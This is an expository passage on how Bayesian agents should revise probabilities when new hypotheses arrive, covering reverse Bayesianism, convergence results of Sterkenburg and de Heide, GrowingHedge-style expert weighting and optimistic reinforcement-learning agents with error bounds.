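In both the coin example and the hybrid procedure, the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same when the agent adds a new hypothesis. Economists reached a similar rule from assumptions about choice. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010, final version 2013) describes a person who knows of certain possible acts and consequences. A state of the world specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences give four states. If the person discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, five of them new. If she instead discovers a third act, there are eight, because each old state splits in two. Philosophers call the first kind of change expansion and the second refinement.

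Karni and Vierø assume that the person maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery. They also assume that her ranking of lotteries with known odds doesn't depend on which acts she is considering. With some further assumptions linking her choices before and after, they conclude that new states take probability from the old ones in proportion. For old events A and B with positive probability,

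P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

where P⁺ is the probability after the discovery. The philosopher Richard Bradley, who defends a version of the rule, uses the weather as an example. Suppose you give cold rain a probability of 0.4 and cold snow 0.1, and then realise that it might be misty instead. If you give mist 0.2, cold rain should fall to 0.32 and cold snow to 0.08, so that rain is still four times as likely as snow.

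The rule does not require mist to get 0.2. Schipper (2025) stresses in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that many new probability assignments satisfy it. In the coin example, the rule would allow the new hypothesis 1% or 99% instead of 63%, as long as the fair coin stayed 228 times as probable as the coin with bias 0.25. The agent still needs a prior weight and a likelihood to choose among these assignments.

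The original rule also doesn't cover discoveries that eliminate an old possibility. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the theory so that the probability of some old states can fall to zero when a new consequence is discovered.

### When the ratios should change

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020), Anna Mahtani argues that no purely formal version of the ratio rule can be right. She describes two cases that have the same structure but different answers.

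In one example, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear someone singing in the shower and give the landlord and Bob a probability of 0.5 each. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, the probability that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. It then occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If the ratios between all these probabilities had to stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" would still be equally probable, so the other tenant would get probability 0. It seems more reasonable to keep only the ratio between Bob and the landlord, perhaps giving each of the three people 1/3. The probability that the singer is a tenant then rises to 2/3.

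In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair British ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so heads and "lands lion up" each have a probability of 0.5. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads should stay at 0.5, because the picture on the other side doesn't affect how likely a fair coin is to land heads, and the lion and Stonehenge should share the other 0.5. If you instead kept the ratio between heads and the lion, as you did with the landlord and Bob, heads might fall to 1/3.

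A defender of the rule could try to split the change into two steps. You first become aware of the other tenant and give this possibility a probability of zero, which preserves every ratio, and then you raise that probability. Mahtani replies that the second step can't be conditioning, because conditioning never raises a probability of zero.

Mahtani's own explanation is that you had an attitude towards a second tenant before you thought of one. Suppose the singer suddenly shouts that he is the second tenant. You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if you have often stayed with Bob and his landlord in their small flat. Mahtani argues that this difference must come from attitudes you already had, and that these attitudes also determine how your probabilities should change. If they amount to probabilities, you had a background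 prior all along, though you had not consciously formulated it. Mahtani only sketches this account, and it is less helpful for a radically new concept, about which a person may have had no attitude.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reject the ratio rule as a general requirement for a different reason, which is that a new idea can be evidence about old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give three examples:

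- Nineteenth-century physicists had considered whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, but they had never considered special relativity. Learning of the theory and accepting it changed how probable they found the different answers.
- You see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning your surprise party, and an affair now seems less likely compared with an ordinary friendship.
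- You are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. It occurs to you that the difficulty of the language also varies. You think the cinema's owner would choose easy language, which you associate with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely.

Steele and Stefánsson consider several replies. One is that "the speed of light is the same for every observer" expresses a different proposition once you know about relativity, so no old ratio has changed. They answer that this would save the rule but remove most of its content. Another is that the film example only corrects careless reasoning, since you already knew what the owner was like. They respond that you couldn't have drawn that conclusion before you realised that films differ in difficulty. They also reject splitting each example into a change that preserves ratios and a later change in belief, because nothing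 would prompt the later change.

The relativity example is a weaker objection to the ratio rule if the rule applies only to complete hypotheses and not to every prediction they make. When the agent in the coin example adds the coin with bias 0.8, its probability of heads on the next toss rises from about 0.50 to 0.69. The odds of heads more than double, even though the ratio between the probabilities of the two old hypotheses does not change. The agent has made no mistake, since its beliefs are exactly those of the full prior conditioned on the larger set. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the ratio rule may be defensible for sets of mutually inconsistent theories, the case Wenmackers and Romeijn discuss. A Bayesian agent's candidate environments are also mutually inconsistent.

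Even there, the rule can fail if the original weight of a hypothesis belonged to a broader category. Suppose the inspector knows from past records that half of all kitchens are careful. She gives probability 1/2 to a careful kitchen with an infection rate of 1% and 1/2 to a careless one with a rate of 20%. Before ordering anything, she realises that a careless kitchen might instead have a rate of 40%. The three hypotheses exclude one another, but the new hypothesis should get its probability only from the other careless one, as in the Stonehenge case, because she still knows that half of all kitchens are careful. A prior over the whole class would have avoided the problem, because it would not have given the 20% hypothesis the weight of every careless kitchen.

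### Do the arguments for conditioning settle the matter?

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew takes six of the Bayesian arguments for conditioning on new evidence and applies them to new hypotheses. The arguments come in three pairs, each with one version about practical gains and one about the accuracy of beliefs. Although all six support conditioning on new evidence, they lead to different conclusions about what an agent should do when its awareness grows.

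According to one pair of arguments, the agent should adopt whichever plan for revising its beliefs has the highest expected value. To calculate that value, the agent has to list in advance what it might learn, such as the possible results of an experiment. It can't list hypotheses it has never thought of, because listing them would make it aware of them. So it can't do the calculation for new hypotheses, and these arguments permit any way of responding to them.

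A second pair requires the agent's current probabilities to be a weighted average of its possible future ones. An agent that violates this requirement will accept bets now and later that together guarantee a loss. Pettigrew shows that the requirement is weak. Suppose you think your friend Jan is equally likely to be on the left or on the right. You plan to raise the right to 7/12 if you learn of a distinction within the left, and to raise the left to 7/12 if you learn of a distinction within the right. Neither change makes much sense, but the plan meets the requirement because each side's two possible future probabilities average to 1/2.

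The last pair selects the new beliefs with the best expected performance under the old ones. For refinement, this means keeping all the old probabilities, which Pettigrew thinks is too strict. Suppose you have no information about Jan's politics and give 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew considers it reasonable to give each of the four positions 1/4, as you would have done if you had known about them from the start, even though this raises "liberal" from 1/3 to 1/2. One could object that the result depends on how finely you divide each position. Pettigrew replies that, at least in politics, the usual hierarchy of categories is not a reliable guide to how common each position is.

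For expansion, these arguments again permit anything, because the old probabilities don't cover all the possibilities. The old probabilities can even lead you to accept bets that could lose you money but can't make you any. If you give each of the three positions a probability of 1/3, you would be willing to pay £1 for a bet on each one that returns £3 if Jan holds that position. With all three bets, you break even if Jan holds one of the positions and lose £3 if she turns out to be a leftist, a possibility you hadn't considered.

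Pettigrew concludes that old probabilities guide an agent only while it continues to accept them, and that a new possibility can give it a reason to stop accepting them. Typically, the agent realises that it would have started with different priors if it had known of the possibility. It may then choose a new prior over the enlarged set and condition that prior on all its evidence. This uses old evidence as the hybrid procedure does, but the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities can change.

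Schipper shows that even a small doubt about the prior can make an agent appear to break the ratio rule. In a version of his example, an agent is 90% confident in a prior that gives an event a probability of 1/2 and 10% confident in one that gives it 2/3. It acts on the prior it is most confident in. When it becomes aware of a new distinction, it can extend the first prior in ten ways, each with 9% confidence, but the second in only one way, with 10% confidence. The agent now acts on the second prior, and its probability for the event jumps from 1/2 to 2/3. This happens only because the agent picks a single prior. If it averaged over the priors, as an ordinary Bayesian mixture does, its probability for the event would be about 0.517 both before and after.

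### Keeping orthodox Bayesianism

Chloé de Canson thinks that new hypotheses give Bayesians no reason to abandon the standard theory. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), de Canson treats every new hypothesis as a refinement, even one that seems to expand the set of possibilities. Suppose you are about to unwrap a book and have considered only that it might be a novel or a collection of poems. Your possibilities are novel, poems and "something else". When you first hear of short stories, you split "something else" into short stories and a smaller remainder. The total range of possibilities stays the same, but you can now make a finer distinction within it.

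This requires a catch-all with an ordinary probability, and most writers on the subject think there is no principled way to assign one. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all is even well defined for the agent, who would need some grasp of all the possibilities to subtract the known ones. De Canson answers that people can know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing what it contains. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a book, "something other than a novel or poems" may be the most probable option. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may reasonably expect the present ones to fail too. Ordinary hypotheses can also be hard to assess. A person with no training in physics may have no idea how probable supersymmetry is, or even what it says. De Canson adds that the standard theory needs the catch-all anyway, because an agent that assigns a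 probability to "novel or poems" must also assign one to its negation.

The case is harder when someone is convinced that every book must be a novel or a collection of poems, and so has no "something else" to split. De Canson classes this as a failure to recognise what is and isn't necessarily true. She sees no additional difficulty, because the standard theory already has trouble with such failures: it requires agents to know every logical truth. This may be right, but it doesn't help the person decide what to believe after discovering the mistake.

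De Canson explains how to represent a new hypothesis but leaves open what probability it should get. Her examples show that an agent can sometimes judge how probable the catch-all is. Once data arrive, the agent also needs to know how probable those data are under the catch-all. Suppose that the agent with the two original coins gives the catch-all the remaining prior weight of 1/4 and, for lack of a better idea, assumes that all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses are equally probable under it. After the eight heads, the catch-all has a probability of 33%, so no hypothesis that the agent splits off from it can have more. But a coin with bias 0.8 and a prior weight of 1/8 should by then be considerably more probable than the fair coin. To give it that probability, the agent has to change its earlier assumption about the catch-all, which conditioning doesn't allow.

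A prior over the whole class avoids this conflict, because the probability that the catch-all gives to the data is then the weighted average of the probabilities its hypotheses give. For the class of all computable environments, that average exists, but no program can calculate it exactly.

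## Does the agent still converge on the truth if new hypotheses never stop arriving?

When a fixed class of hypotheses contains the true environment, a Bayesian agent's forecasts merge with the true probabilities. An agent that keeps adding hypotheses may lose this guarantee, because each new hypothesis takes probability from those already present, including the true one. Some philosophers think rationality requires convergence on the truth, a view that *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) traces to proposals by David Freedman and Rudolf Carnap in 1963. If rationality does require it, a procedure for adding hypotheses that destroys convergence is defective, even if each step looks sensible.

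Sterkenburg and de Heide test the procedures of Wenmackers and Romeijn against this requirement. They ask whether the agent's forecasts of the next observation approach the true probabilities once someone has stated the true hypothesis. They assume nothing about where hypotheses come from, and the agent has to accept every hypothesis it receives, even one designed to fit the data.

### When the newcomers stop

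If only finitely many hypotheses ever arrive, the agent converges on the truth under every procedure. After the last arrival, it has a fixed set of hypotheses in which the truth has positive weight, so it is an ordinary Bayesian agent and the merging theorem applies.

Sterkenburg and de Heide don't want to rely on this case, since nobody would know that the true hypothesis had been found and the search could end. Scientists usually look for new hypotheses only when the existing ones fit badly, but a rule that requires this can make the agent keep a poor hypothesis too long or admit a false one. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a system with such a rule. When the error of its best current model exceeds a threshold, a language model proposes a batch of new models, which the system scores on the data so far. In a noisy environment, even the true model's error will repeatedly exceed a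 low threshold, so under a rule like this new hypotheses may never stop arriving.

### False newcomers that keep taking probability

Under the silent procedure, the agent directly chooses a newcomer's current probability. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the agent already has this hypothesis, and people keep proposing new hypotheses on which the next toss is certain to be tails. If the agent gives each newcomer probability 0.15, its probability for tails is at least 0.15 each time one arrives, while the true probability is 0.10. The next toss will probably refute the newcomer, but another one follows later, so the agent's forecasts never converge to the true probability.

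Sterkenburg and de Heide state the example for any share that exceeds one tenth by a fixed margin, but smaller shares can have the same effect. If the agent gives each new hypothesis 5% and the true coin has the other 95%, the agent's probability of tails is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 instead of the true 0.1.

One might hope to prevent this by making the agent choose a prior for the newcomer and then score it on the old data. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this way of enlarging a set of models "extending the conversation", and *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) endorses it. But unless the newcomer ruled out something that has already happened, the agent can reach any current probability by choosing a suitable prior. How large that prior has to be depends on how well the newcomer fits the past:

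| Probability the newcomer gives to the past data | Prior it needs for a current probability of 10% |
|---|---|
| One third of the agent's own | 25% |
| Equal to the agent's own | 10% |
| 1, after 10 typical tosses | less than 0.5% |
| 1, after 100 typical tosses | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |

Ten typical tosses of this coin contain nine heads. The true hypothesis gives any particular sequence with nine heads a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, while a hypothesis tailored to that sequence gives it 1. Sterkenburg and de Heide calculate that a prior of 1/200 is then enough to raise the tailored hypothesis's posterior probability above 10%. This hypothesis overfits, meaning it reproduces accidental details of the past that don't help predict the future. Overfitting newcomers are the hardest case for convergence, because even a small prior gives them a large share of the posterior. They are also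 the most natural case, because people tend to formulate new hypotheses after looking at the data.

### Why a limited catch-all is not enough

The hybrid procedure looks safer. The agent has to take each newcomer's prior from the catch-all, so the priors of all newcomers together can't exceed what the catch-all had. (This assumes that the catch-all has a definite probability. If it has none, there is no limit, and the hybrid procedure fails in the same way as the silent one.)

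Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the limit does not guarantee convergence on the truth. In their counterexample, the coin is fair and the agent already has the hypothesis that it is fair. The new hypotheses receive a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the catch-all's remaining prior, so that prior never runs out. Each new hypothesis assigns a probability of 1 to all past tosses and then makes a biased forecast of the next toss.

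For instance, suppose the catch-all has a prior of 1/8 when the agent adopts the true hypothesis. The tenth newcomer then gets a prior of 1/8 × 1/1,024 = 1/8,192. If all the older hypotheses gave each of the last 15 tosses a probability of 1/2, their priors multiplied by their probabilities for the data add up to at most 1/32,768. The newcomer is therefore at least four times as probable as all of them together. If it forecasts heads with probability 0.9 and the others with 1/2, the agent's forecast is at least 0.82. The eleventh newcomer has half the prior of the tenth, but it can have the same effect if it arrives after one more toss. This can continue forever because each newcomer can be delayed as long as necessary, so convergence fails on every possible sequence of tosses.

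This is surprising, because the true hypothesis always keeps its prior, so the mixture that the agent rebuilds from its current hypotheses at each stage contains a grain of truth. But the merging theorem applies to the forecasts of a mixture that exists before the data. A new hypothesis that overfits the tosses arrives after them, so it contributed nothing to the agent's forecasts of them.

The relevant quantity is the agent's actual record, which we can write as A(h). It is the product of the probabilities that the agent gave to each observation in h just before it happened. For the theorem to apply to these forecasts, there must be a constant c > 0 such that

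A(h) ≥ c·μ(h)

for every history h. In the example, each newcomer causes one bad forecast. If the toss then lands tails, the agent gave that outcome less than 1/4, while the truth gave it 1/2, so the ratio of A(h) to μ(h) falls by more than half. On a sequence where j newcomers have misled the agent in this way, the ratio is below 2^(−j), and no constant c is small enough for every j.

The failure depends on choosing priors after seeing the data, as in the earlier example of the device that was certain to produce the ten results that occurred. It does not arise if every hypothesis the agent might add is on a list with weights fixed in advance that sum to at most 1. Once the true hypothesis is in the working set, the forecasts converge, even if the data determine which hypotheses the agent adds and when. Hutter's argument about MDL carries over because the hypotheses far down the list have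 too little total weight to keep disturbing the forecasts.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives a new hypothesis the weight 2^(−K) that it would have had from the start, then updates that weight on all the old evidence. A hypothesis that lists 100 typical tosses of a fair coin needs about 100 extra bits, which divides its weight by about 2¹⁰⁰ and cancels its advantage in fit. A short, general hypothesis that explains the same data keeps its advantage. However, no program can calculate K in general.

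### Crediting newcomers with the agent's own record

Sterkenburg and de Heide restore convergence without fixing the weights in advance. Their first version limits the total current probability that the agent may ever give to new hypotheses, and sets a maximum below 1 for any single new hypothesis. This works, but they regard it as mainly a technical device, because a reserve of posterior probability has no natural interpretation.

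In their preferred version, which they call forward-looking, the agent takes a new hypothesis's prior from a limited catch-all, as in the hybrid procedure. But it sets the hypothesis's probability for the past data equal to A(h), the probability the agent itself gave that data, regardless of what the hypothesis would have predicted. The new hypothesis therefore starts as if it had predicted the past as well as the agent did, and its current probability equals its prior share of the enlarged set. From then on, the agent updates that probability using the hypothesis's own forecasts.

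The proof shows that later newcomers can only take a limited amount from the true hypothesis. Let τ be the catch-all's prior when the true hypothesis enters, and let v be the current probability of the true hypothesis at that time. If the next newcomer reduces the catch-all's prior from τ to τ′, its share is (τ − τ′)/(1 − τ′), so every older hypothesis keeps a fraction

(1 − τ)/(1 − τ′)

of its probability. The newcomer after that leaves a fraction (1 − τ′)/(1 − τ″), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied, each denominator cancels the next numerator, and the product never falls below 1 − τ. Hence, for any later data x,

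A(x | h) ≥ (1 − τ)·v·μ(x | h)

So the agent's actual forecasts have the grain of truth that they lacked under the hybrid procedure, and the merging theorem applies to them.

The inequality also limits the total error. By the same argument as for a fixed mixture, the expected sum of squared errors after the true hypothesis has arrived is at most ln(1/v) + ln(1/(1 − τ)). The second term is the most that an endless stream of false hypotheses can add to the bound, and it is about 0.13 when τ = 1/8.

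The guarantee holds with probability 1 for any rule that determines which hypotheses arrive, and with what weights, after each possible history. The sequences on which convergence fails may differ from rule to rule. This variation is unavoidable even for an ordinary Bayesian agent. For any infinite sequence of tosses, the agent's initial set can include a hypothesis that predicts exactly that sequence, and if the sequence occurs, the agent will converge on certainty instead of 1/2. Sterkenburg and de Heide also construct a single countable class, containing the fair coin, in which for any sequence there is a choice of prior weights that makes the forecasts fail on it.

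The result covers only the next observation, which is a more important limitation for an agent that acts. The agent's current forecast of the distant future leaves out hypotheses that will arrive before then, so it can differ from the forecasts the agent will eventually make. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that forecasts of the whole future also merge with the truth, but they have not proved this, even for forecasts a fixed number of steps ahead.

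### The price of ignoring old evidence

In the earlier coin example, the agent adds a coin with bias 0.8 after seeing 8 heads in 10 tosses. The agent had assigned those tosses a probability of 0.00065, about a tenth of their probability under the new hypothesis. The forward-looking rule uses the agent's lower figure to weight the new hypothesis, which therefore gets only its share of the prior weights, 1/7 or about 14%, instead of the 63% it would get using its own probability for the tosses. The agent's probability of heads on the next toss is then 0.54 instead of 0.69.

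The device that was certain to produce exactly those ten results also gets 14%, instead of 99.6%. The rule treats both new hypotheses alike until they have made some forecasts. Under this rule, general relativity would have received no credit for explaining the orbit of Mercury, and its supporters would have had to wait for new observations.

Sterkenburg and de Heide think the neutral treatment makes sense even apart from convergence. One argument is that a hypothesis would otherwise benefit twice from the data that prompted it, since its prior probably reflects them already. This argument is more persuasive for the tailor-made device than for the coin with bias 0.8, which someone could easily have thought of before the first toss.

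Ignoring old evidence has a small effect if the true hypothesis arrives early. If the coin with bias 0.8 is the true one, the bound on the agent's total future error is ln(1/0.14), or about 1.9, instead of ln(1/0.63), or about 0.5. The effect is larger for a hypothesis that arrives late, because its prior comes from a reserve that earlier arrivals have depleted. Suppose the coin with bias 0.8 arrives tenth, with a prior of 1/8,192, and almost all the remaining probability is on a fair coin. The biased coin would need about 47 new tosses, on average, to catch up with the fair coin. If old evidence counted and the agent had already seen 100 typical tosses, the biased coin would be far ahead on arrival.

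This revives Earman's worry that late theories start with too little probability to compete. Sterkenburg and de Heide respond that their analysis points to the opposite danger, that new theories accumulate too much probability. That is true of the procedures they criticise, but under their own rule a good fit to old data can no longer make up for a small prior. The agent can reduce the problem by drawing on the reserve more slowly. If the i-th newcomer gets a fraction 1/(i(i+1)) of the original reserve, the tenth starts with probability 1/880 and needs about 35 tosses instead of 47. The proof of convergence works for any such schedule.

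### Growing sets of experts

The forward-looking rule comes from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning in which a learner combines the forecasts of several experts. An expert can be any source of forecasts, such as a person, a program or a statistical model. The theory doesn't assume that any expert is right. It measures the learner's regret relative to each expert, which is the learner's total loss minus that expert's.

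With logarithmic loss, a forecaster that gave probability p to what happened loses −ln p. The standard algorithm, Hedge, gives expert i an initial weight πᵢ and multiplies it by e^(−loss) after each step. Because e^(−loss) = p, this is Bayes' rule. If the initial weights sum to 1, the regret relative to expert i is at most ln(1/πᵢ), whatever the data.

The theory treats each hypothesis as a specialist, an expert that may abstain at some steps, so a hypothesis that has not yet arrived is one that has abstained so far. Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk proposed in 2009 that the learner should count an abstaining specialist as making the learner's own forecast. The learner can still compute that forecast from the active experts alone, because adding a number equal to a weighted average doesn't change the average. For example, if two active experts with weights 0.5 and 0.3 give rain probabilities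 of 0.6 and 0.2, their weighted average is 0.45. It stays at 0.45 if an absent expert with weight 0.2 is also counted as forecasting 0.45.

Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, use this device in an algorithm called GrowingHedge. When expert i arrives, the learner gives it the weight

πᵢ·e^(−L)

where L is the learner's own total loss up to that point. The learner can choose πᵢ on the expert's arrival, and it need not know how many experts will follow. It stores only the weights of experts that have arrived, and its computing time per step is proportional to their number.

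Under logarithmic loss, e^(−L) is the product of the probabilities that the learner gave to past observations, which is A(h). So GrowingHedge gives a newcomer a starting weight equal to its prior times A(h), just as the forward-looking rule does. In the coin example, L is about 7.33, and the newcomer again gets 1/7. Sterkenburg and de Heide acknowledge that they drew on this literature.

Mourtada and Maillard prove that, from the arrival of expert i onwards, the learner's regret relative to it under logarithmic loss is at most

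ln[ (π₁ + π₂ + … + π_M) / πᵢ ]

where M is the number of experts that have arrived by the time of the comparison. The πᵢ don't have to sum to 1. One useful choice is to give an expert that arrives alone at step s the value 1/s. The sum up to step T is then at most 1 + ln T, so the regret is at most ln s + ln(1 + ln T). For an expert that arrives at step 1,000, judged at step one million, this is

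ln 1,000 + ln(1 + ln 1,000,000) = 6.9 + 2.7 = 9.6

Over almost a million steps, the learner's total loss exceeds this expert's by at most 9.6, or about 0.00001 per step, however many experts arrive later. If ten experts arrive at step 1,000 and share the starting value equally, the bound rises by ln 10, or about 2.3.

Other choices of π give different bounds for the same expert. The table assumes that one expert arrives at every step.

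| Value of π for the expert arriving at step s | Bound at step one million | Bound at step one trillion | As time goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 27.6 | grows without limit |
| 1/s | 9.6 | 10.3 | grows without limit, very slowly |
| 1/(s(s+1)) | 13.8 | 13.8 | stays at 13.8 |

Only the weights 1/(s(s+1)) have a finite sum, as the convergence proof requires. If the expert is the true hypothesis, these weights keep the expected total error finite, and the learner's forecasts converge. With 1/s, the bound guarantees that the average error goes to zero but does not rule out occasional errors forever. However, the bound for 1/s exceeds the constant 13.8 only after about e¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Over any realistic lifetime, 1/s therefore gives the learner a better guarantee, even though it does not formally ensure convergence.

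With equal values of π, the bound is ln M, and Mourtada and Maillard show that no algorithm can improve on this in general. Suppose M experts agree and are right until the last step, when each assigns probability 1 to a different outcome. The learner must give at least one of these outcomes a probability of 1/M or less. If that outcome occurs, the learner's regret relative to the expert that predicted it is at least ln M.

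In a changing environment, there may be no single expert that predicts well throughout. GrowingHedge also has a regret of at most (k + 1)·ln M against a sequence of experts that switches k times, always to an expert that has just arrived. It handles switches back to an older expert less well, because that expert's weight may have become tiny. To handle these switches, Mourtada and Maillard add a step that redistributes a fraction 1/t of the total weight among all the experts present at time t. This adds at most ln T to the regret, plus the logarithm of the time of each switch to an older expert.

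### Agents whose models come and go

A real agent also runs out of memory. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) adapts GrowingHedge to a reinforcement learning agent that can remove models as well as add them. A human operator supplies new models while the agent runs. The agent, called DynamicHedgeAIXI, weights the models by how well they predict rewards and takes the action with the highest weighted average of their reward estimates.

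The main theorem assumes that the data come from a sequence of available models that switches k times, always to a new arrival. If the agent looks H steps ahead, rewards are at most 1, and N models have arrived in total, the expected squared differences between the agent's value estimates and the sequence's own add up to at most 4kH³·ln N. With k = 5, H = 10 and N = 100, this is about 92,000. A single squared difference can be around 100, so the bound is informative only after several hundred steps. The bound concerns the accuracy of value estimates for the policies that come with the models, and it does not show that the agent's actions are good.

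Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, a small taxi simulation, and the control of an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people. Every 4,000 steps, they replaced the lowest-weight model with a new one. One version of the agent reset the weight at each replacement, and the other gave the new model the old one's weight. Both versions improved as better models arrived, but the one that reset the weight improved faster, especially in the taxi simulation. In rock-paper-scissors, that version was unstable at first, probably because the resets repeatedly shifted weight away from models that were already good, but it eventually played optimally.

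The newcomers in these experiments were designed to become more informative over time, so the experiments don't test the danger that worried Sterkenburg and de Heide. But they do show how an agent can use old evidence without giving a newcomer extra weight for fitting it. Each new model trained on the preceding 4,000 steps before it entered, so the old data improved its forecasts, but its starting weight still depended on the agent's record. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adopts a slightly modified version of the agent for environments with several learners.

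## How many mistakes must an agent make with a finite class, and why does the bound fail for infinite ones?

A forecaster sees the next observation whatever it predicted, so every observation tests all of its candidates, but an agent that chooses its actions sees only the results of the actions it takes. On the earlier machine, Left always gives a reward of 0.5, and Right gives a reward of 1 either every time or never. If a Bayes-optimal agent gives too little weight to the candidate in which Right always gives 1, it pulls Left forever and learns nothing about Right. The agent gives both candidates positive weight, so it has a grain of truth, which is enough for good prediction but not for good decisions.

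In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) avoid this failure for every finite class by changing how the agent chooses its actions.

### The optimistic agent

Suppose the class is finite, all its environments are deterministic, and one of them is the true one. The agent then does the following:

1. For each surviving candidate, calculate the highest value that any policy could achieve in it from the current history.
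2. Select the candidate with the highest such value and follow its best policy.
3. After each step, discard every candidate that predicted a different observation or reward.
4. If the selected candidate has survived, keep following the same policy. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

On the machine above, with γ = 0.9, the best policy is worth 10 in the candidate where Right pays and 5 in the other, so the agent, which doesn't use prior weights, starts by pulling Right. If Right pays, the agent keeps pulling it. If not, the agent discards that candidate and pulls Left after that. The failed attempt reduces the value of its policy from 5 to 4.5.

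Optimism violates one condition of the betting argument for Bayesian agents, that an agent accepts a bet exactly when it would reject the other side. Sunehag and Hutter require only that an agent that rejects one side must accept the other, so it may accept both. The resulting agent has several probability assignments and accepts a bet if at least one of them gives it a positive expected payoff. Taking both sides of a bet together could cause a sure loss, but Sunehag and Hutter reply that the agent takes one bet at a time, and that accepting may be the only way to learn the outcome.

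For example, suppose one option has a return between 0.2 and 0.85, and another has a return between 0.7 and 0.8. A Bayesian with uniform beliefs over these ranges expects 0.525 from the first and 0.75 from the second, so it chooses the second. The optimist tries the first because it might be worth 0.85. Neither agent would choose a third option worth between 0 and 0.3.

### Why a false candidate can do no harm

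The optimistic agent may follow a false candidate forever. For example, suppose Left always pays 1 and Right always pays 0.8, but the selected candidate predicts that Right pays 0. The agent pulls Left every time, so it never discovers the mistake, but it also loses no reward.

The same reasoning works in general. If no observation ever contradicts the selected candidate ν, then the agent's policy π earns exactly the rewards that ν predicted. The agent selected ν because its best policy was worth at least as much as the best policy in any other survivor, and the true environment μ always survives. Therefore

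V(π, μ, h) = V(π, ν, h) ≥ the best achievable value in μ after h

No policy can do better than the best achievable value, so the two sides are equal and the agent acts optimally.

This argument needs ν to remain the most promising candidate for as long as it survives. Suppose that another surviving candidate later allowed a higher value than ν. Both candidates correctly predicted the rewards up to that point, so a policy that took the same actions and then switched to the better plan would have been worth more in the other candidate from the beginning, and the agent would have selected that candidate instead of ν. This reasoning relies on the constant discount factor, which ensures that the agent's ranking of future plans doesn't change just because time passes.

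A finite class allows only finitely many contradictions. After the last one, the agent is exactly optimal at every step.

### Counting the errors

An ε-error is a time step at which the agent's policy is worth more than ε less than the best policy from the same history. To count these errors, one first has to know how far ahead the agent needs to look. Rewards more than ℓ steps away are worth at most γ^ℓ/(1 − γ) in total, and this equals ε when

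ℓ = ln[ 1/(ε(1 − γ)) ] / ln(1/γ)

If the selected candidate predicts the next ℓ steps correctly, the agent's policy is within ε of the best. So an ε-error can occur only during the ℓ steps before a contradiction. If the class M has |M| members, there are at most |M| − 1 contradictions, because nothing ever contradicts the true environment. Since ln(1/γ) is at least 1 − γ, the number of ε-errors is at most

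(|M| − 1) · ln[ 1/(ε(1 − γ)) ] / (1 − γ)

With 10 candidates, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 9 × ln(100)/0.1, or about 415 steps. The maximum value is 10, so ε is 1% of the maximum. If γ rises to 0.99999 and ε stays at 1% of the maximum, the bound increases to about 4.1 million steps.

The bound limits the number of errors but not when they happen. Two candidates may agree for a million steps, and the agent may make its errors when they finally differ. The bound also grows without limit as ε shrinks to zero, so Sunehag and Hutter need a separate proof that the agent eventually becomes exactly optimal.

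A more serious limitation is that an ε-error is defined relative to the best policy from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has ruined its prospects makes no further errors. In Hutter's standard example, one action leads to the highest reward forever ("heaven") and another to the lowest ("hell"), and the agent has no way to tell which is which. The wrong choice counts as one error, and every action after it is equally good.

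Sunehag and Hutter stress that no agent can guarantee a good outcome in such environments. The bound means more if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. When it can't, they suggest ruling out any action that leads to disaster in at least one candidate environment, then choosing optimistically among the remaining actions. This doesn't help in the heaven-and-hell example, where it rules out both actions.

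### Discarding candidates when outcomes are random

In a stochastic environment, a false candidate may never give the observed history a probability of zero. The agent therefore compares the probability that each candidate gives to the history with the highest probability that any candidate gives it. It discards ν when

ν(h) / (highest probability of h under any candidate) < z

where z is a threshold between 0 and 1.

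An unlucky agent could discard the true environment this way. When the data come from μ, the ratio ν(h)/μ(h) has an expected value of at most 1 at every step. A theorem by Joseph Doob then implies that the probability of the ratio ever reaching 1/z is at most z. There are |M| − 1 false candidates, so the probability that the agent ever discards the true environment is at most z(|M| − 1). With 10 candidates and z = 0.001, this bound is 0.9%.

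A lower threshold z makes the agent less likely to discard the true environment, but it also keeps false candidates longer. Suppose a lever pays out with probability 0.7 and a false candidate puts this probability at 0.3. Each payout multiplies the false candidate's probability relative to the truth by 3/7, and each failure multiplies it by 7/3. To discard that candidate, the agent needs 6 more payouts than failures if z = 0.01, which takes 15 pulls on average, and 9 more if z = 0.001, which takes 22.5. The threshold also has to fall as the class grows, because the bound on the probability of discarding the truth is z(|M| − 1). For an infinite class, this bound is infinite for every positive z, so the argument gives no guarantee.

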